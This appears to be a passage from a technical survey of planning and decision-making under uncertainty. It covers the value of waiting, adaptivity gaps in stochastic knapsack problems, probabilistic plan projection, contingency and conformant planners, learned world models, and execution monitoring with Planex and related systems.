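Pindyck calculates that the firm should build at once instead of waiting if the factory costs less than $642. At $600, seeing next year's price is still worth about $23 to a firm that waits, but a year's delay costs about $45. Below $550, the firm would build next year even at the low price, so seeing the price first would not change its decision and is worth nothing. Pindyck also mentions costs of delay that the example omits, such as a competitor entering the market first.

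Economists measure the value of waiting in two ways. The $114 is what Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value, the value of learning to someone who is going to wait anyway. The $86 is what Avinash Dixit and Pindyck call option value in their later book on investment, the net gain from being able to postpone. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) shows that the two are different, although Fisher had argued that they were equivalent. It also gives an exact rule for using quasi-option value. The firm adds it to what the project would be worth if the firm could do it later but learned nothing in the meantime, and waits if the total is larger than the profit from acting now. For the $800 factory, the total is about $114 plus $273, which is more than $300. A positive quasi-option value is therefore not a sufficient reason to wait, as the $600 factory shows.

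The effect can be large. In simulations, the economists McDonald and Siegel found that, under reasonable assumptions, it may be best to wait until a project's benefits are twice its cost. Measurements of real decisions are scarcer, and their results differ. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of tropical forests in Costa Rica, in which the value of waiting justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. In a survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the compensation people wanted for giving up a year of learning was more than 75 percent of what they would pay on average for the improvement. That survey had only 158 respondents and measured stated preferences.

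Waiting can do permanent damage. In the OECD's example of climate policy, waiting avoids unrecoverable spending but lets irreversible warming continue. The agent then has to compare the sizes of the two losses. The case for waiting is clearest for all-or-nothing projects. If a firm can choose how much to build, the prospect of learning more does not always favor a smaller start.

### The adaptivity gap

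Theoretical computer scientists study how much observation can improve results across a class of problems. For each problem, they divide the best expected result with observation by the best without it. The *adaptivity gap* of the class is the largest of these ratios, or their least upper bound (supremum) if there is no largest. When lower results are better, they invert the ratio. If only the probability p varies in the courier example, the gap is 10/7, or about 1.43, and it occurs at p = 0.7.

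Brian Dean, Michel Goemans and Jan Vondrák introduced the term in 2004 for the stochastic knapsack problem, in which an agent puts items into a knapsack of fixed capacity. The agent knows each item's value but learns its size only by putting it in. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026) focus on the harsher of two versions in *Stochastic Knapsack*, where the agent loses everything if the knapsack overflows. They compare it to a drone that collects samples on one battery charge and loses all of them if the battery runs out during the mission.

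A drone has two samples to collect, each worth 1. The first uses either 40 or 60 percent of the battery, with equal probability, and the second uses 50 percent. If the drone never checks its battery, it can collect one sample and be sure of getting 1, or try for both and get 2 half the time and nothing otherwise, which also averages 1. If it checks after the first sample and continues only when enough charge is left, it averages 1.5.

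More possible outcomes make the check more useful. Suppose the first sample uses little charge with probability 0.5, a medium amount with probability 0.25, and a lot with probability 0.25. The drone can then collect a second sample worth 1 after low use, a smaller one worth 1/3 after medium use, and nothing after high use. Every blind plan still averages at most 1, but a drone that checks once averages about 1.58. With more and more levels, chosen to maximize the ratio between these averages, that ratio approaches 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69. Barak and Talgam-Cohen prove that in this version a single observation never improves on none by a larger factor.

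The limit for unrestricted observation is still unknown, but Barak and Talgam-Cohen show that it lies between 2 and 8.47. The best earlier bounds were 1.5 and 9.5.

The argument for the lower bound adds items one at a time. Each new item is worth as much as the best blind plan for the items already there. With probability 1/2 it takes up almost no room, and otherwise it nearly fills the knapsack. A blind agent can take only the new item, ignore it, or try for the new item together with the old blind plan. All three options have the same expected value, so the new item doesn't help it. An agent that looks gets the value of the new item for certain, and half the time it still has room to continue with the other items. If the ratio was G before the item was added, it is now at least 1 + G/2. Starting from 1, this gives 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, and so on towards 2.

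The upper bound comes from a blind plan in which the agent sorts the items by value per unit of average size and takes them from the top of the list until their average total size is half the capacity. The items then all fit with probability at least 1/2, because a nonnegative quantity can exceed twice its average at most half the time. A short calculation shows that this plan is worth at least an eighth of what any agent with observation can achieve. The average sizes rarely add up to exactly half the capacity, so the agent has to choose between stopping just short of it, going just over it, and taking only the item at the boundary, which raises the factor from 8 to 8.47.

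Barak and Talgam-Cohen study what happens when the number of observations is limited, because observing often costs something, as with medical tests or prompts to a language model. Observation appears to matter less if an overflow forfeits only the last item. In that case, the gap is between about 1.37 and 4.

### When the gap has no limit

These limits depend on the items being free to try. *Pandora's Knapsack via Simple Policies* (Barak, Berlin and colleagues, 2025) adds a cost that the agent pays for each item before learning its size, and proves that the adaptivity gap then has no upper limit.

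An invented workday shows how this happens. A contractor has an endless supply of jobs that each cost $99 to start and pay $100 on completion. With probability 0.98 a job takes almost no time, and with probability 0.02 it takes exactly the rest of the day. A contractor who looks at the clock does jobs until one of them fills the day. That takes 50 jobs on average, for a profit of $50. A contractor who fixes the number of jobs in advance should do only one, for a profit of $1. A second job would earn $1 if there were time for it and lose $99 if there weren't, an average loss of $1, and further jobs would also lose money on average. The ratio of the two profits is 50 to 1, and it can grow without limit if the profit on each job shrinks further compared with its cost.

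Barak and colleagues show that such thin margins are the only cause of the problem. Let α be the largest ratio of cost to expected profit among the jobs. The gap between fixed plans and full observation grows in proportion to α. If the agent keeps a fixed order but may stop early, the gap still grows in proportion to √α. If it may also skip jobs when too little time is left, it gets within a constant factor of the best possible result. An agent with thin margins therefore has to track how much time is left, but it doesn't need a separate plan for every possible history.

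Rubinstein and Singla prove in *Secretary, Prophet, and Stochastic Probing via Big-Decisions-First* (2026) that the gap is also unbounded in *stochastic probing*, where tests are free but rules limit which ones the agent may run. For example, an employer may be allowed to interview only certain combinations of candidates, and to hire only certain combinations of those it has interviewed. With n candidates and arbitrary rules, the gap can grow as fast as (log n)², apart from much smaller factors. Squaring the number of candidates then makes the gap about four times as large. Earlier work shows that the gap stays below a constant if the only rule about hiring is a maximum number of people.

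In their construction, the agent moves through a branching tree and collects whatever is on the branches it takes. Each junction has L² branches, and each branch is good, meaning it has something on it, with probability 1/L². An agent that observes can test all the branches at a junction, take a good one if there is one, and do the same at the next junction. When L is large, it finds a good branch at about 63 percent of junctions. A blind agent has to choose its path in advance, so each branch on its path is good with probability only 1/L². The most valuable branches come first, because Rubinstein and Singla's general principle is to resolve high-stakes decisions early.

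### Worst cases and ordinary cases

Researchers design the problems behind these lower bounds to make blind planning look as bad as possible. Barak and Talgam-Cohen, for example, simplify the distributions, adjust the values until the blind options are equally good, and then search for the largest ratio. Everyday problems seldom have such exact ties. If the drone's first sample uses 40 percent of the battery with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, trying for both samples averages 1.8 and checking in between averages 1.9. That one change cuts the gain from 50 percent to about 6 percent.

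An adaptivity gap also doesn't measure how often hard cases occur, because its definition assigns no probabilities to the problems in a class. It is a ratio, so it doesn't show how much is at stake either. The contractor who looks at the clock earns 50 times as much as the one who doesn't, but only $49 more. The drone's gain is only 6 percent, but it comes to $100,000 if each sample is worth a million dollars.

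An upper bound can help an agent decide whether to make an observation. In the harsher knapsack problem, the best blind plan always achieves at least 59 percent of what the agent could achieve with a single observation, since 1/1.69 is about 0.59. The agent can rely on this without knowing whether its own case is typical. To find out whether it would lose 41 percent or almost nothing by not observing, it has to calculate the value of observing for its own items.

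## How can an agent predict a plan's results when outcomes are uncertain?

An agent can calculate the value of observing only if it knows how well each plan would do on average. For the courier, this took one multiplication because only the door was uncertain. With many uncertain steps, the agent has to project the plan action by action, as Strips did, but also account for every possible sequence of outcomes.

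### Projection with probabilities

The agent starts with a list of the states it might be in and the probability of each. For each state on the list, it works out which states the first action could lead to and divides the old state's probability among them. It repeats this for each remaining action. After the last action, it adds up the probabilities of the states in which the goal holds.

Suppose the courier robot takes the short way with a parcel on an open tray. Its plan is to swipe the key card, go through the door and drive up the ramp behind it. As before, the door is open with probability 0.7, and the key card opens a locked door nine times out of ten. On the ramp, the parcel falls off one time in ten.

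| Course of events | Probability | Parcel delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Door open, parcel stays on | 0.63 | Yes |
| Door open, parcel falls off | 0.07 | No |
| Door locked, card works, parcel stays on | 0.243 | Yes |
| Door locked, card works, parcel falls off | 0.027 | No |
| Door locked, card fails | 0.03 | No |

The plan succeeds with probability 0.63 + 0.243 = 0.873. In general, let pₜ(s) be the probability that the agent is in state s after t actions. Then

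pₜ₊₁(s′) = Σₛ pₜ(s) · P(s′ | s, aₜ)

Here P(s′ | s, aₜ) is the probability that action aₜ leads from s to s′. It replaces the transition function T, which gave a single next state.

If every step has two possible outcomes, the number of courses doubles with each step, so a 20-step plan has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. The formula merges courses that reach the same state, so it doesn't list each one separately. Once the card has been swiped, it makes no difference whether the door was already open or the card opened it, so the robot adds the two probabilities, 0.7 and 0.27, and continues with 0.97.

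How much merging helps depends on the problem. If a robot tries 20 times to move one square along a corridor, and any attempt may fail, only the number of successful attempts matters, so the million possible courses end in 21 states. But if the robot loads 20 different boxes, any of which may break, every course leaves a different set of boxes intact, so none of the courses can be merged.

The agent can also work through the most likely courses first and stop when it runs out of time. If each of 20 steps fails one time in ten, only 1,351 courses contain three failures or fewer, but their total probability is about 0.87. If the agent examines these and finds that the plan works in courses with a total probability of 0.8, the plan's chance of success is between 0.8 and 0.93.

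Mark Drummond and John Bresina built a planner in 1990 that keeps extending its projections in this way while time allows. *Transformational Planning of Reactive Behavior* (McDermott, 1992) describes how the planner explores possible scenarios and stores what to do in each as a rule that pairs a condition with an action. The robot's set of rules becomes steadily more competent as the planner runs.

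### Leaving out what doesn't matter

Early planners usually kept projection manageable by assuming that the planner always knew the state of the world, or that an action could be projected only if it had its intended effect. Steve Hanks argued against both restrictions in *Practical Temporal Projection*. His system allows uncertain states and lets an action's effects depend on the circumstances, but it distinguishes only the outcomes that are relevant to the planner's questions about the resulting state.

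The saving depends on how much information the planner requests. In the example with the boxes, if the planner queries only whether the box of medicine arrived intact, the projector needs two outcomes and can ignore the other 19 boxes. A query about a second box raises the number to four, and querying every box brings it back to a million.

Sometimes the agent can avoid the growth by projecting parts of the plan separately. Pollock illustrates this with a problem involving 300 blocks on a table. Each block has a button that makes a robot arm try to lift it off the table. Each press costs $2, and each removed block earns $100. Half the blocks are greasy, and the arm lifts those only one time in ten, but it always lifts the others. There are 300 turns for pressing buttons, and looking at the table between turns costs $1. Everyone Pollock tried this on immediately gave the best plan, which is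 to press each button once and never look.

The agent only needs to do the calculation for one block. A first press removes the block with probability 0.55 and earns $53 on average after its cost, so 300 first presses earn $15,900 on average. Looking could at best identify a block that is still there and therefore greasy. Pressing its button again would bring in only $10 on average and use up a turn that could go to a new block.

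Pollock suggests that a planner could work this way too, planning for each block separately, assuming provisionally that the whole plan's value is the sum of its parts' values, and then searching for interactions that make the assumption false. For example, if the arm overheated after 100 presses, the sum would be wrong. Pollock admits that proving such a plan optimal is harder than finding it, and that the details are still unclear.

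### Sampling

An agent can also simulate the plan many times, choosing each uncertain outcome at random with the right probability, and count how often the plan succeeds. If the true success rate is p and the agent makes n independent runs, the standard error of its estimate is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a success rate of 0.7 and 100 runs, the standard error is about 0.046, so the estimate will usually fall between 0.61 and 0.79. The formula doesn't include the number of steps in the plan, so a plan with a million possible courses of events needs no more runs than a plan with two, although each run takes longer.

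The method is weaker at detecting small differences and rare failures. If one plan works 75 percent of the time and another 70 percent, an agent that compares them using 100 runs each will prefer the worse one about a fifth of the time. If a plan leads to disaster once in a hundred executions, there is a 37 percent chance that 100 runs will contain no disaster. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

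McDermott needed sampling because his plans were whole computer programs, with loops, interrupts and steps for sensing the world. Most general questions about such programs are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer them in every case. His planner, XFRM, therefore generates a few scenarios and checks them for problems. To generate each scenario, it runs the plan through the same interpreter that controls the robot, but when the plan calls for moving the robot's hand, XFRM only records the movement. When the plan calls for sensing, XFRM generates an observation that fits the scenario so far.

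The projector, which builds on Hanks's work, settles uncertain facts only when something in the plan depends on them. If the plan checks whether it is raining, and the model gives rain a probability of 0.6, the projector draws an answer at random. It then stores the answer so that a second check at the same moment gives the same result.

XFRM makes only three projections of each plan and averages their values, so it can easily miss a flaw. A plan that fails one time in ten will succeed in all three projections 73 percent of the time. XFRM also uses the projections to find ways to improve the plan. If a robot with two hands tries to carry three balls, the planner can find the moment when the robot has no free hand, then try changing the plan so that the robot either delivers one ball earlier or fetches a box.

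Meanwhile, the robot carries out a default plan. When XFRM finds a plan that it predicts will work better, it puts the new plan into the running controller, and the robot starts it from wherever it is. This is safe only for some jobs. If someone tells the robot to send up three puffs of smoke, and the planner replaces the plan after the second puff, the robot starts again and sends up five in total. McDermott therefore allows only commands to bring about or preserve a state of affairs, such as "go to location (4,4)", because the robot can pursue these without knowing what it has already done.

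In McDermott's first experiment, a simulated robot had to deliver three balls to two places. It took an average of 917 seconds in four trials with the default plan, and 633 seconds in seven trials with XFRM running. McDermott warns against relying on the size of the difference, because the simulated world could not keep up with the planner, which gave the planner extra time. In another test, the job was impossible because the robot had to take two identical pyramids to different places and could not tell them apart. Without the planner, it traveled to the pyramids and failed after 179 seconds, while with the planner it gave up after 22 seconds. Each version had only one trial, but the example shows that projection can help even without precise probabilities, since a robot that predicts certain failure can skip the trip.

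### What sensing does at each time

A planner can project how an action such as pushing a box will change the world. A sensing action mainly changes what the agent knows, so its effects at planning time and execution time are quite different, as Bacchus and Petrick (1998) point out in *Modeling an Agent's Incomplete Knowledge During Planning and During Execution*. Their example is a program that lists the files in a directory. While planning, the program can predict that it will know which files are there after listing them, but it can't predict which files it will find.

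They model the agent's knowledge as a set of possible worlds, meaning all the ways things could be as far as the agent knows. The agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every world in the set. Write K(φ) for "the agent knows φ", where φ might be "this file is readable". After a planned check of the file, the agent can count on

K(φ) or K(not φ)

The planner divides the set of possible worlds into a group where the file is readable and a group where it isn't, and has to keep both. The agent that carries out the check during execution can discard one of them.

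Bacchus and Petrick keep these kinds of knowledge in separate databases. The first holds ordinary facts. The second holds statements whose truth the agent will have learned by a given point in the plan, and the third lists the values it will have learned by then, such as the size of a file. The fourth records which of the agent's lists are complete, so that it can infer that a file missing from a complete list doesn't exist. The agent usually has to carry out an action to get such a list, because knowing that it will learn the contents isn't enough to work out which files are missing.

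The courier's probabilities work the same way. At planning time, the action of looking at the door splits the plan into two branches. In one, with probability 0.7, the robot knows that the door is open, and in the other, with probability 0.3, it knows that the door is locked. The robot can now plan a different next action for each branch, though it still believes that the door is open with probability 0.7.

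Bacchus and Petrick require that an agent know at planning time that its plan will work, and that it know enough at each step of execution to carry the plan out. They take this requirement from Hector Levesque, a logician and computer scientist. The plan "dial the right combination" opens a safe in every possible world, but an agent that doesn't know the combination can't carry it out. The plan has to include a step such as reading the combination from a note. At planning time, the agent only needs to know that the note will have the combination.

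### Contingency planners

*Planning for Contingencies*, by Pryor and Collins, describes Cassandra, a program that builds plans with a branch for every outcome that matters. It represents an uncertain outcome by adding a precondition that the planner can neither observe nor influence. For instance, a faulty soft-drink machine delivers a drink if an unknown condition has one value and keeps the money if it has the other. Someone who understood the mechanism might be able to predict the result, so the uncertainty reflects what the planner doesn't know, and the machine itself may not be random.

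A contingency is one combination of outcomes for all the relevant sources of uncertainty. Cassandra labels each goal with the contingencies in which the plan must achieve it, and each step with those in which the agent must perform it. Negative labels mark the contingencies in which a step would do harm. Suppose the goal is to have a coin heads up, and the plan starts with tossing it. If the coin lands tails up, the agent has to turn it over. Cassandra gives the turning step a negative label for heads, because turning the coin then would leave it tails up.

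The labels are useful only if the agent can find out which contingency it is in. Cassandra therefore adds an explicit decision step wherever the plan branches, and treats getting the knowledge needed for that decision as another goal. The courier robot, for example, has to decide whether to go through the door or turn back, so it first has to go and look at the door. Keeping the decision separate from the observation lets the planner check that gathering the information doesn't interfere with the rest of the plan.

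Pryor and Collins report that Cassandra doesn't use probabilities, so it prepares for a very unlikely outcome as carefully as for a common one, and it doesn't consider whether an outcome is worth preparing for. It also ignores events that the agent doesn't cause, and it was too slow for practical use. The number of contingencies is a problem for any planner of this type, since ten independent sources of uncertainty with two outcomes each produce 1,024 contingencies. Bacchus and Petrick conclude that an agent must often carry out some actions before planning further, to avoid planning for cases that never occur, but that those actions may make the goal unreachable. The choice between planning branches in advance and replanning during execution depends largely on that risk.

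### Conformant planners

Some plans work in every case without any observation. Smith and Weld (1998), in *Conformant Graphplan*, call the search for such plans conformant planning. For example, if it is hard to tell whether an instrument is sterile but easy to sterilize it, an agent can sterilize it without checking first. The courier's plan to go the long way is conformant because it doesn't depend on the door.

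Smith and Weld use a standard test problem in which a bomb is hidden in one of two packages. The agent can disarm the bomb by dunking its package in a toilet. It doesn't know which package holds the bomb, but it can dunk both. According to Pryor and Collins, the version of Cassandra they describe can't find the plan to dunk both, because it only looks for ways to choose between courses of action that suit different contingencies.

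Smith and Weld's planner builds a separate graph of possible actions and results for each possible world, then searches all the graphs together for a conformant plan, which is one set of actions that reaches the goal in every world. The agent can't confine an action to one world, so when the planner selects an action for one world, it also has to compute what that action would do in all the others. Suppose that one of two packages holds a bomb, and that dunking a package in the toilet defuses any bomb inside but clogs the toilet, which prevents further dunking. Dunking the first package solves the problem if it holds the bomb, but otherwise clogs the toilet before the bomb can be dunked. The planner finds that no conformant plan exists. An agent with an X-ray machine could still succeed by scanning the packages and dunking the one that holds the bomb.

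Both kinds of planning are harder than classical planning in the worst case. With n yes-or-no facts, there are 2ⁿ states, and a classical planner looks for a path through them. When the state is uncertain, a planner has to search through sets of states, of which there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ. Five facts give 32 states and more than four billion sets of states.

Computer scientists have worked out how hard it is to decide whether a plan that is certain to work exists. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that this problem is PSPACE-complete for classical planning, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the description. Patrik Haslum and Peter Jonsson proved in 1999 that conformant planning is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory may have to grow exponentially. Jussi Rintanen proved in 2004 that contingency planning is 2-EXPTIME-complete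 when the agent observes only part of the state, so the running time may grow as an exponential of an exponential. If the agent can see the whole state after every action, contingency planning is only EXPTIME-complete, so it is no harder than conformant planning and possibly easier.

These are worst cases, and practical planners often do much better. But projection alone can be hard. Backstrom (1992) reports in *On the Computational Complexity of Planning and Story Understanding* that computing the consequences of a set of events is intractable even under severe restrictions, partly because the order of the events may not be fully known. Twenty events can happen in more than 10¹⁸ orders. But Backstrom adds that checking whether a plan is valid is tractable for a broad class of plans.

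### Learned models

All these methods start from a model someone has supplied. Researchers now also train neural networks, including language models, to predict what an agent will observe after an action. They call such a network a world model, and an agent can use it to predict a plan's results by feeding each prediction back in as the starting point for the next.

Small errors add up over the steps of a plan. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* calculates the chance of at least one error in a plan, assuming that errors at different steps are independent. If the model is right with probability q at each step, it gets all n steps right with probability qⁿ. A model with 95 percent accuracy per step would get all 20 steps of a plan right about 36 percent of the time (0.95²⁰). To get them all right nine times out of ten, it would need an accuracy of about 99.5 percent per step.

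Assuming that errors are independent can make the estimated chance of an error-free prediction too high or too low. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes how a slightly wrong prediction becomes part of the input for the next one and moves the predicted course further from the training data, which makes later errors more likely. On the other hand, errors may be concentrated in a few hard situations. If a model makes no errors in half of its tasks and errs at 10 percent of steps in the rest, its average accuracy is 95 percent, but it completes 20 steps without an error 56 percent of the time.

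A prediction error also may not affect whether the plan works. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Word to World*, using language models they had trained on records of agents acting in text environments. They had agents choose actions while the model predicted the environment's responses, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. The table gives their results for a model based on Qwen2.5-7B, with success rates averaged over seven agents.

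| Environment | Next state predicted exactly | Success when acting in the real environment | Success when replaying actions chosen in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 61.5% | 59.2% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 98.6% | 45.4% | 41.1% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 70.6% | 99.5% | 91.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 79.1% | 30.2% | 20.1% |

In TextWorld, the model's predictions were exactly right only 70.6 percent of the time. If errors were independent and any one of them made a plan fail, only 3 percent of ten-step plans would succeed, but the replayed actions succeeded in more than 90 percent of tasks. Much of the gap arises because an exact comparison counts a prediction as an error even when it describes the correct state in different words.

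In WebShop, the model was more accurate per step, but a third of the successes disappeared. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to the variety of search results. The model has to predict which products the shop will show, and the agent then chooses among products that may not be there. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the researchers gave the model a full description of the starting state, including things the agent couldn't see. Those two tests were therefore close to the case of certainty, in which acting adds little information, so their results are weaker evidence of how well an agent could plan in an unfamiliar house.

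*PatchWorld* (2026) tested how well world models written as computer programs predict several steps ahead. Each model received the real actions, but its own predicted observations in place of the real ones. After five steps, the best program scored 0.58 on a measure of how well the predicted words matched the real ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The score of an earlier system, WorldCoder, fell only from 0.63 to 0.57 as the predictions got longer, so most of its error was present from the start.

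Other people's decisions are harder to predict than the rules of an environment. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested language models on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write orders in secret and then carry them out at the same time. A model based on Qwen3-8B that they trained on 20,000 Diplomacy examples predicted the next board exactly in 65.1 percent of cases when given everyone's orders, but in only 20.8 percent when given one player's orders, the only orders a player knows when planning. GPT-6-Sol's accuracy, without special training, fell from 40.5 to 7.5 percent. In phases with a lot of interaction, no model did better than the crude assumption that the player's own orders would succeed and nobody else would do anything.

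Larger models and longer histories helped little, which suggests that much of the missing information was unavailable at planning time. Requiring an exact match is also a strict test of a prediction about uncertain events. Someone who knows that ten coins are fair will still guess all ten tosses correctly only once in 1,024 attempts, on average. Such a model would be more useful for sampling many possible sets of orders and projecting the plan against each, which is the same splitting and adding as before.

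But Ni and colleagues also found that the models overestimated how often plans would succeed, and more sampling can't correct that if the model's probabilities are wrong. If a model ignores the other players, for example, even ten thousand runs will give a precise but inaccurate estimate. Picking the plan with the highest estimate also adds bias, even when the model is correct. If an agent tests ten plans 100 times each, and every plan has a true success rate of 0.7, the highest of the ten estimates will average about 0.77. The agent should therefore expect the plan it chooses to do somewhat worse than predicted, and it can get a less biased estimate by testing that plan again with new runs.

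*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* recommends using several models, so that their disagreement reveals uncertainty, and keeping predicted sequences of actions short. These methods reduce the accumulation of errors but don't eliminate it. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) describe a similar accumulation in *The Horizon Gap*, their survey of language-model agents, and cite evidence that some world models can plan only as far ahead as their effective memory reaches. Short predictions can still be valuable when a single step is irreversible. Li and colleagues found that agents did better when they used the world model to check such actions before taking them, which requires accurate prediction of only about one step.

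## How does an agent check, while acting, that its plan still works?

While acting, a robot can compare its predictions with what it observes. Munson's 1971 paper classifies executives, the programs that carry out a robot's plan, by how much of this checking they do. The simplest executive takes a complete plan and runs it without checking. The most thorough one compares the robot's model of the world with the plan after every step, and it also accepts incomplete plans.

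A blind executive needs no sensors and never pauses, but it succeeds only if nothing goes wrong. If each step of a 20-step plan fails one time in ten, a blind executive completes the plan about 12 percent of the time. An executive that notices each failure and retries the step once completes the plan about 82 percent of the time, but it has to know what to check for and spend time checking after every attempt. If the executive accepts incomplete plans, the planner can leave open what it doesn't know yet, such as which desk will be free, but the robot may then set off on a course that it can't finish.

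### Working backwards from the goal

The executive only needs to test the facts on which the remaining steps depend. Comparing the whole state of the world with the state that the planner predicted would be far too strict. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) reports that the model of Shakey's seven rooms, eight doors and several boxes typically contained about 160 statements. If the executive required all of them to match, it would stop the plan whenever someone moved a box in an unused room.

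Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, gives a rule for finding those facts. It belongs to Planex, the executive that recovered when Rosen moved Shakey's boxes. Start with the facts that establish the goal, then go back through the plan one step at a time. At each step, cross out the facts that the step makes true and add the facts that it needs before it can start:

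Kᵢ = preᵢ ∪ (Kᵢ₊₁ − addᵢ)

Here preᵢ is the set of facts that step i needs, and addᵢ is the set that it makes true. Kᵢ is the condition for starting from step i, which Fikes calls a kernel model. The rule can leave out the facts that a step makes false, because Strips has already checked that no step removes a fact that a later step needs.

Suppose the courier robot is in the mailroom and has to deliver a parcel to a desk in the office next door. Its plan has three steps.

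| Step | Needs | Makes true | Condition for starting here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Load the parcel | Robot in mailroom, parcel in mailroom, tray empty | Parcel on tray | Robot in mailroom, parcel in mailroom, tray empty, door open |
| 2. Drive through the door | Robot in mailroom, door open | Robot in office | Robot in mailroom, door open, parcel on tray |
| 3. Unload the parcel | Robot in office, parcel on tray | Parcel on desk | Robot in office, parcel on tray |
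| Finished | | | Parcel on desk |

The last column starts at the bottom, with the goal. Step 3 puts the parcel on the desk, so its condition replaces that fact with the two facts step 3 needs. Step 2 puts the robot in the office, so its condition drops that fact, keeps the parcel on the tray, and adds the robot's position and the open door. The condition for step 1 also includes the open door because, although loading doesn't require it, loading is pointless if the robot can't get through afterwards.

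### Skipping, repeating and replanning

Before each action, Planex checks the conditions from last to first and carries out the step for the first one it finds true. If the goal already holds, it stops. If no condition holds, it calls Strips to make a new plan.

This search handles good and bad luck the same way. If a colleague has already put the parcel on the tray, the condition for step 2 holds and the robot drives off without loading. If the gripper slips and the parcel stays where it was, the condition for step 1 still holds and the robot tries again. If the door closes behind the robot, the robot carries on, because the condition for step 3 doesn't depend on the door. If someone takes the parcel off the tray in the office and carries it back to the mailroom, every condition is false and the robot has to replan.

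The search can correct some of the planner's mistakes. Strips occasionally produced plans in which one step undid the step before it. Together, those two steps left the state unchanged, so Planex skipped both.

However, Planex doesn't count attempts. If the courier's gripper is broken, the condition for loading stays true and the robot keeps trying to load. The conditions guarantee success only if the actions have their described effects.

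They also describe the robot's model, so something has to keep the model up to date. In Fikes's worked example, the robot has to push three boxes together, and its model contains three mistakes. The model has the wrong location for box 1, which is already next to box 2. It also leaves out another box that is in the way and lists a closed door as open.

The robot starts the six-step plan by driving to box 1, but bumps into the unknown box on the way. The driving routine backs away, takes a picture and adds the box to the model. The condition for driving to box 1 still holds, so the robot tries again and arrives at an empty spot. The routine takes another picture and corrects box 1's position in the model. Planex can now prove that boxes 1 and 2 are together, so it skips the step of pushing them together and sends the robot to the door to fetch box 3. The door is closed, and no condition holds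 any more.

Planex then gives Strips each of the old conditions as a separate goal instead of having it solve the whole task again, since reaching any of them would put the robot back on its original plan. Strips finds a five-step route through two other doors that brings box 3 into the right room, and the robot finishes with the last step of the old plan. Fikes describes how the run should go and doesn't report a trial, but the example shows how much the method depends on routines that detect what went wrong.

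Planex calls a theorem prover to test each fact, which can be slow. It therefore stores the facts in what Fikes and his coauthors later called a triangle table. Each fact goes in the row of the step that needs it and the column of the step that supplies it. This layout lets Planex test each entry at most once per search. In the courier's plan, for example, finding the door locked rules out steps 1 and 2 together.

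Fikes and colleagues also replace specific objects in a plan with variables, so the executive, Planex, can apply the plan's steps to different objects. Suppose a robot has to go through a second room into a third and finds the door between them locked. Planex may be able to repeat the first part of the plan with different rooms, sending the robot from the second room into a fourth and from there into the third.

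They admit that many of these problems would disappear if the system made a whole new plan after every step, but they reject this as too slow. In four of their test problems, Strips took 2 to 12 minutes to find plans of four to seven steps without using stored plans.

Researchers still use both ideas, even though computers have since become much faster. A recent blog post with the same title as the 1972 paper, *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, describes a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference that used backward computation and variables to learn policies. These policies beat the state of the art in planning. Each condition in the courier's table, paired with its step, is already the kind of rule that makes up a policy.

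### Projecting the rest of the plan

A robot can also check its plan by projection, which means simulating the remaining steps from the state it observes now to see whether they reach the goal. Fritz and McIlraith, in *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution*, call a plan valid in a state if each action will be possible when its turn comes and the goal will hold at the end. They describe a 1998 system by De Giacomo, Reiter and Soutchanski that projects the rest of a robot program every time something unexpected happens.

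Projecting forwards and computing conditions backwards give the same answer when actions have predictable effects. Fritz and McIlraith prove that a backward method like Planex's carries out a step exactly when the plan is valid from that step on and not from any later step. An agent that projects all the remaining steps before each action of a 20-step plan simulates 210 actions during execution, while an agent that computes the conditions at planning time only has to test facts during execution.

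When actions are unreliable, forward projection has an advantage over checking a list of true-or-false conditions, because it shows how the plan's probability of success changes. The courier's earlier plan to swipe its key card, go through the door and drive up the ramp had a success probability of 0.873. If the robot finds the door open, the probability rises to 0.9. If it finds the door locked, the probability falls to 0.81, and if the card then fails, it falls to 0. The plan is still valid when the door is locked, but the lower probability may be a good reason to take the long way instead.

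Software agents can also project from the observed state. In Li and colleagues' 2025 tests, language-model agents did this with a world model to check irreversible actions.

### Is it still the best plan?

A plan can remain valid but no longer be the best one. Suppose the courier robot has set off on the long way, which takes 10 minutes, and the caretaker calls to say that the door on the short way is open. The long way still leads to the goal, so every condition that Planex would test is true. The robot would arrive sooner if it turned around, but these checks would not show this.

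Fritz and McIlraith encountered this problem in RoboCup, a competition in which teams of robots play soccer. A robot typically observes the state of the game ten times a second and has to decide each time whether to replan. Teams either replanned too often or ignored changes in the game.

Their solution applies to planners that use A* search, and it uses information that these planners already have. An A* planner keeps a list of partial plans. For each one, the planner adds the cost so far to an estimate that never exceeds the true remaining cost, and it always extends the partial plan with the lowest total. When the plan with the lowest total reaches the goal, it is optimal, because completing any other plan on the list would cost at least as much.

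Fritz and McIlraith keep that list and add the courses of action that the planner rejected as impossible, since a locked door may later open. For each step, they store formulas that give the total cost of the current plan and of each alternative, based on the state at that step. When the agent observes something unexpected, it recalculates only the formulas that depend on the changed facts. If an alternative is now possible and has a lower total cost, the agent replans. Otherwise, it continues.

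They illustrate this with an agent that buys goods at one of two markets and brings them to a depot. Suppose driving to the first market and on to the depot costs 10, and each item there costs 5. For the second market, the driving costs 16 and each item costs 3. Buying r items therefore costs 10 + 5r at the first market and 16 + 3r at the second. An order of two items costs 20 at the first market and 22 at the second. If the order grows to four items before the agent leaves, the costs become 30 and 28, and the agent should replan. The agent can ignore a price change at a third market that appears in neither formula.

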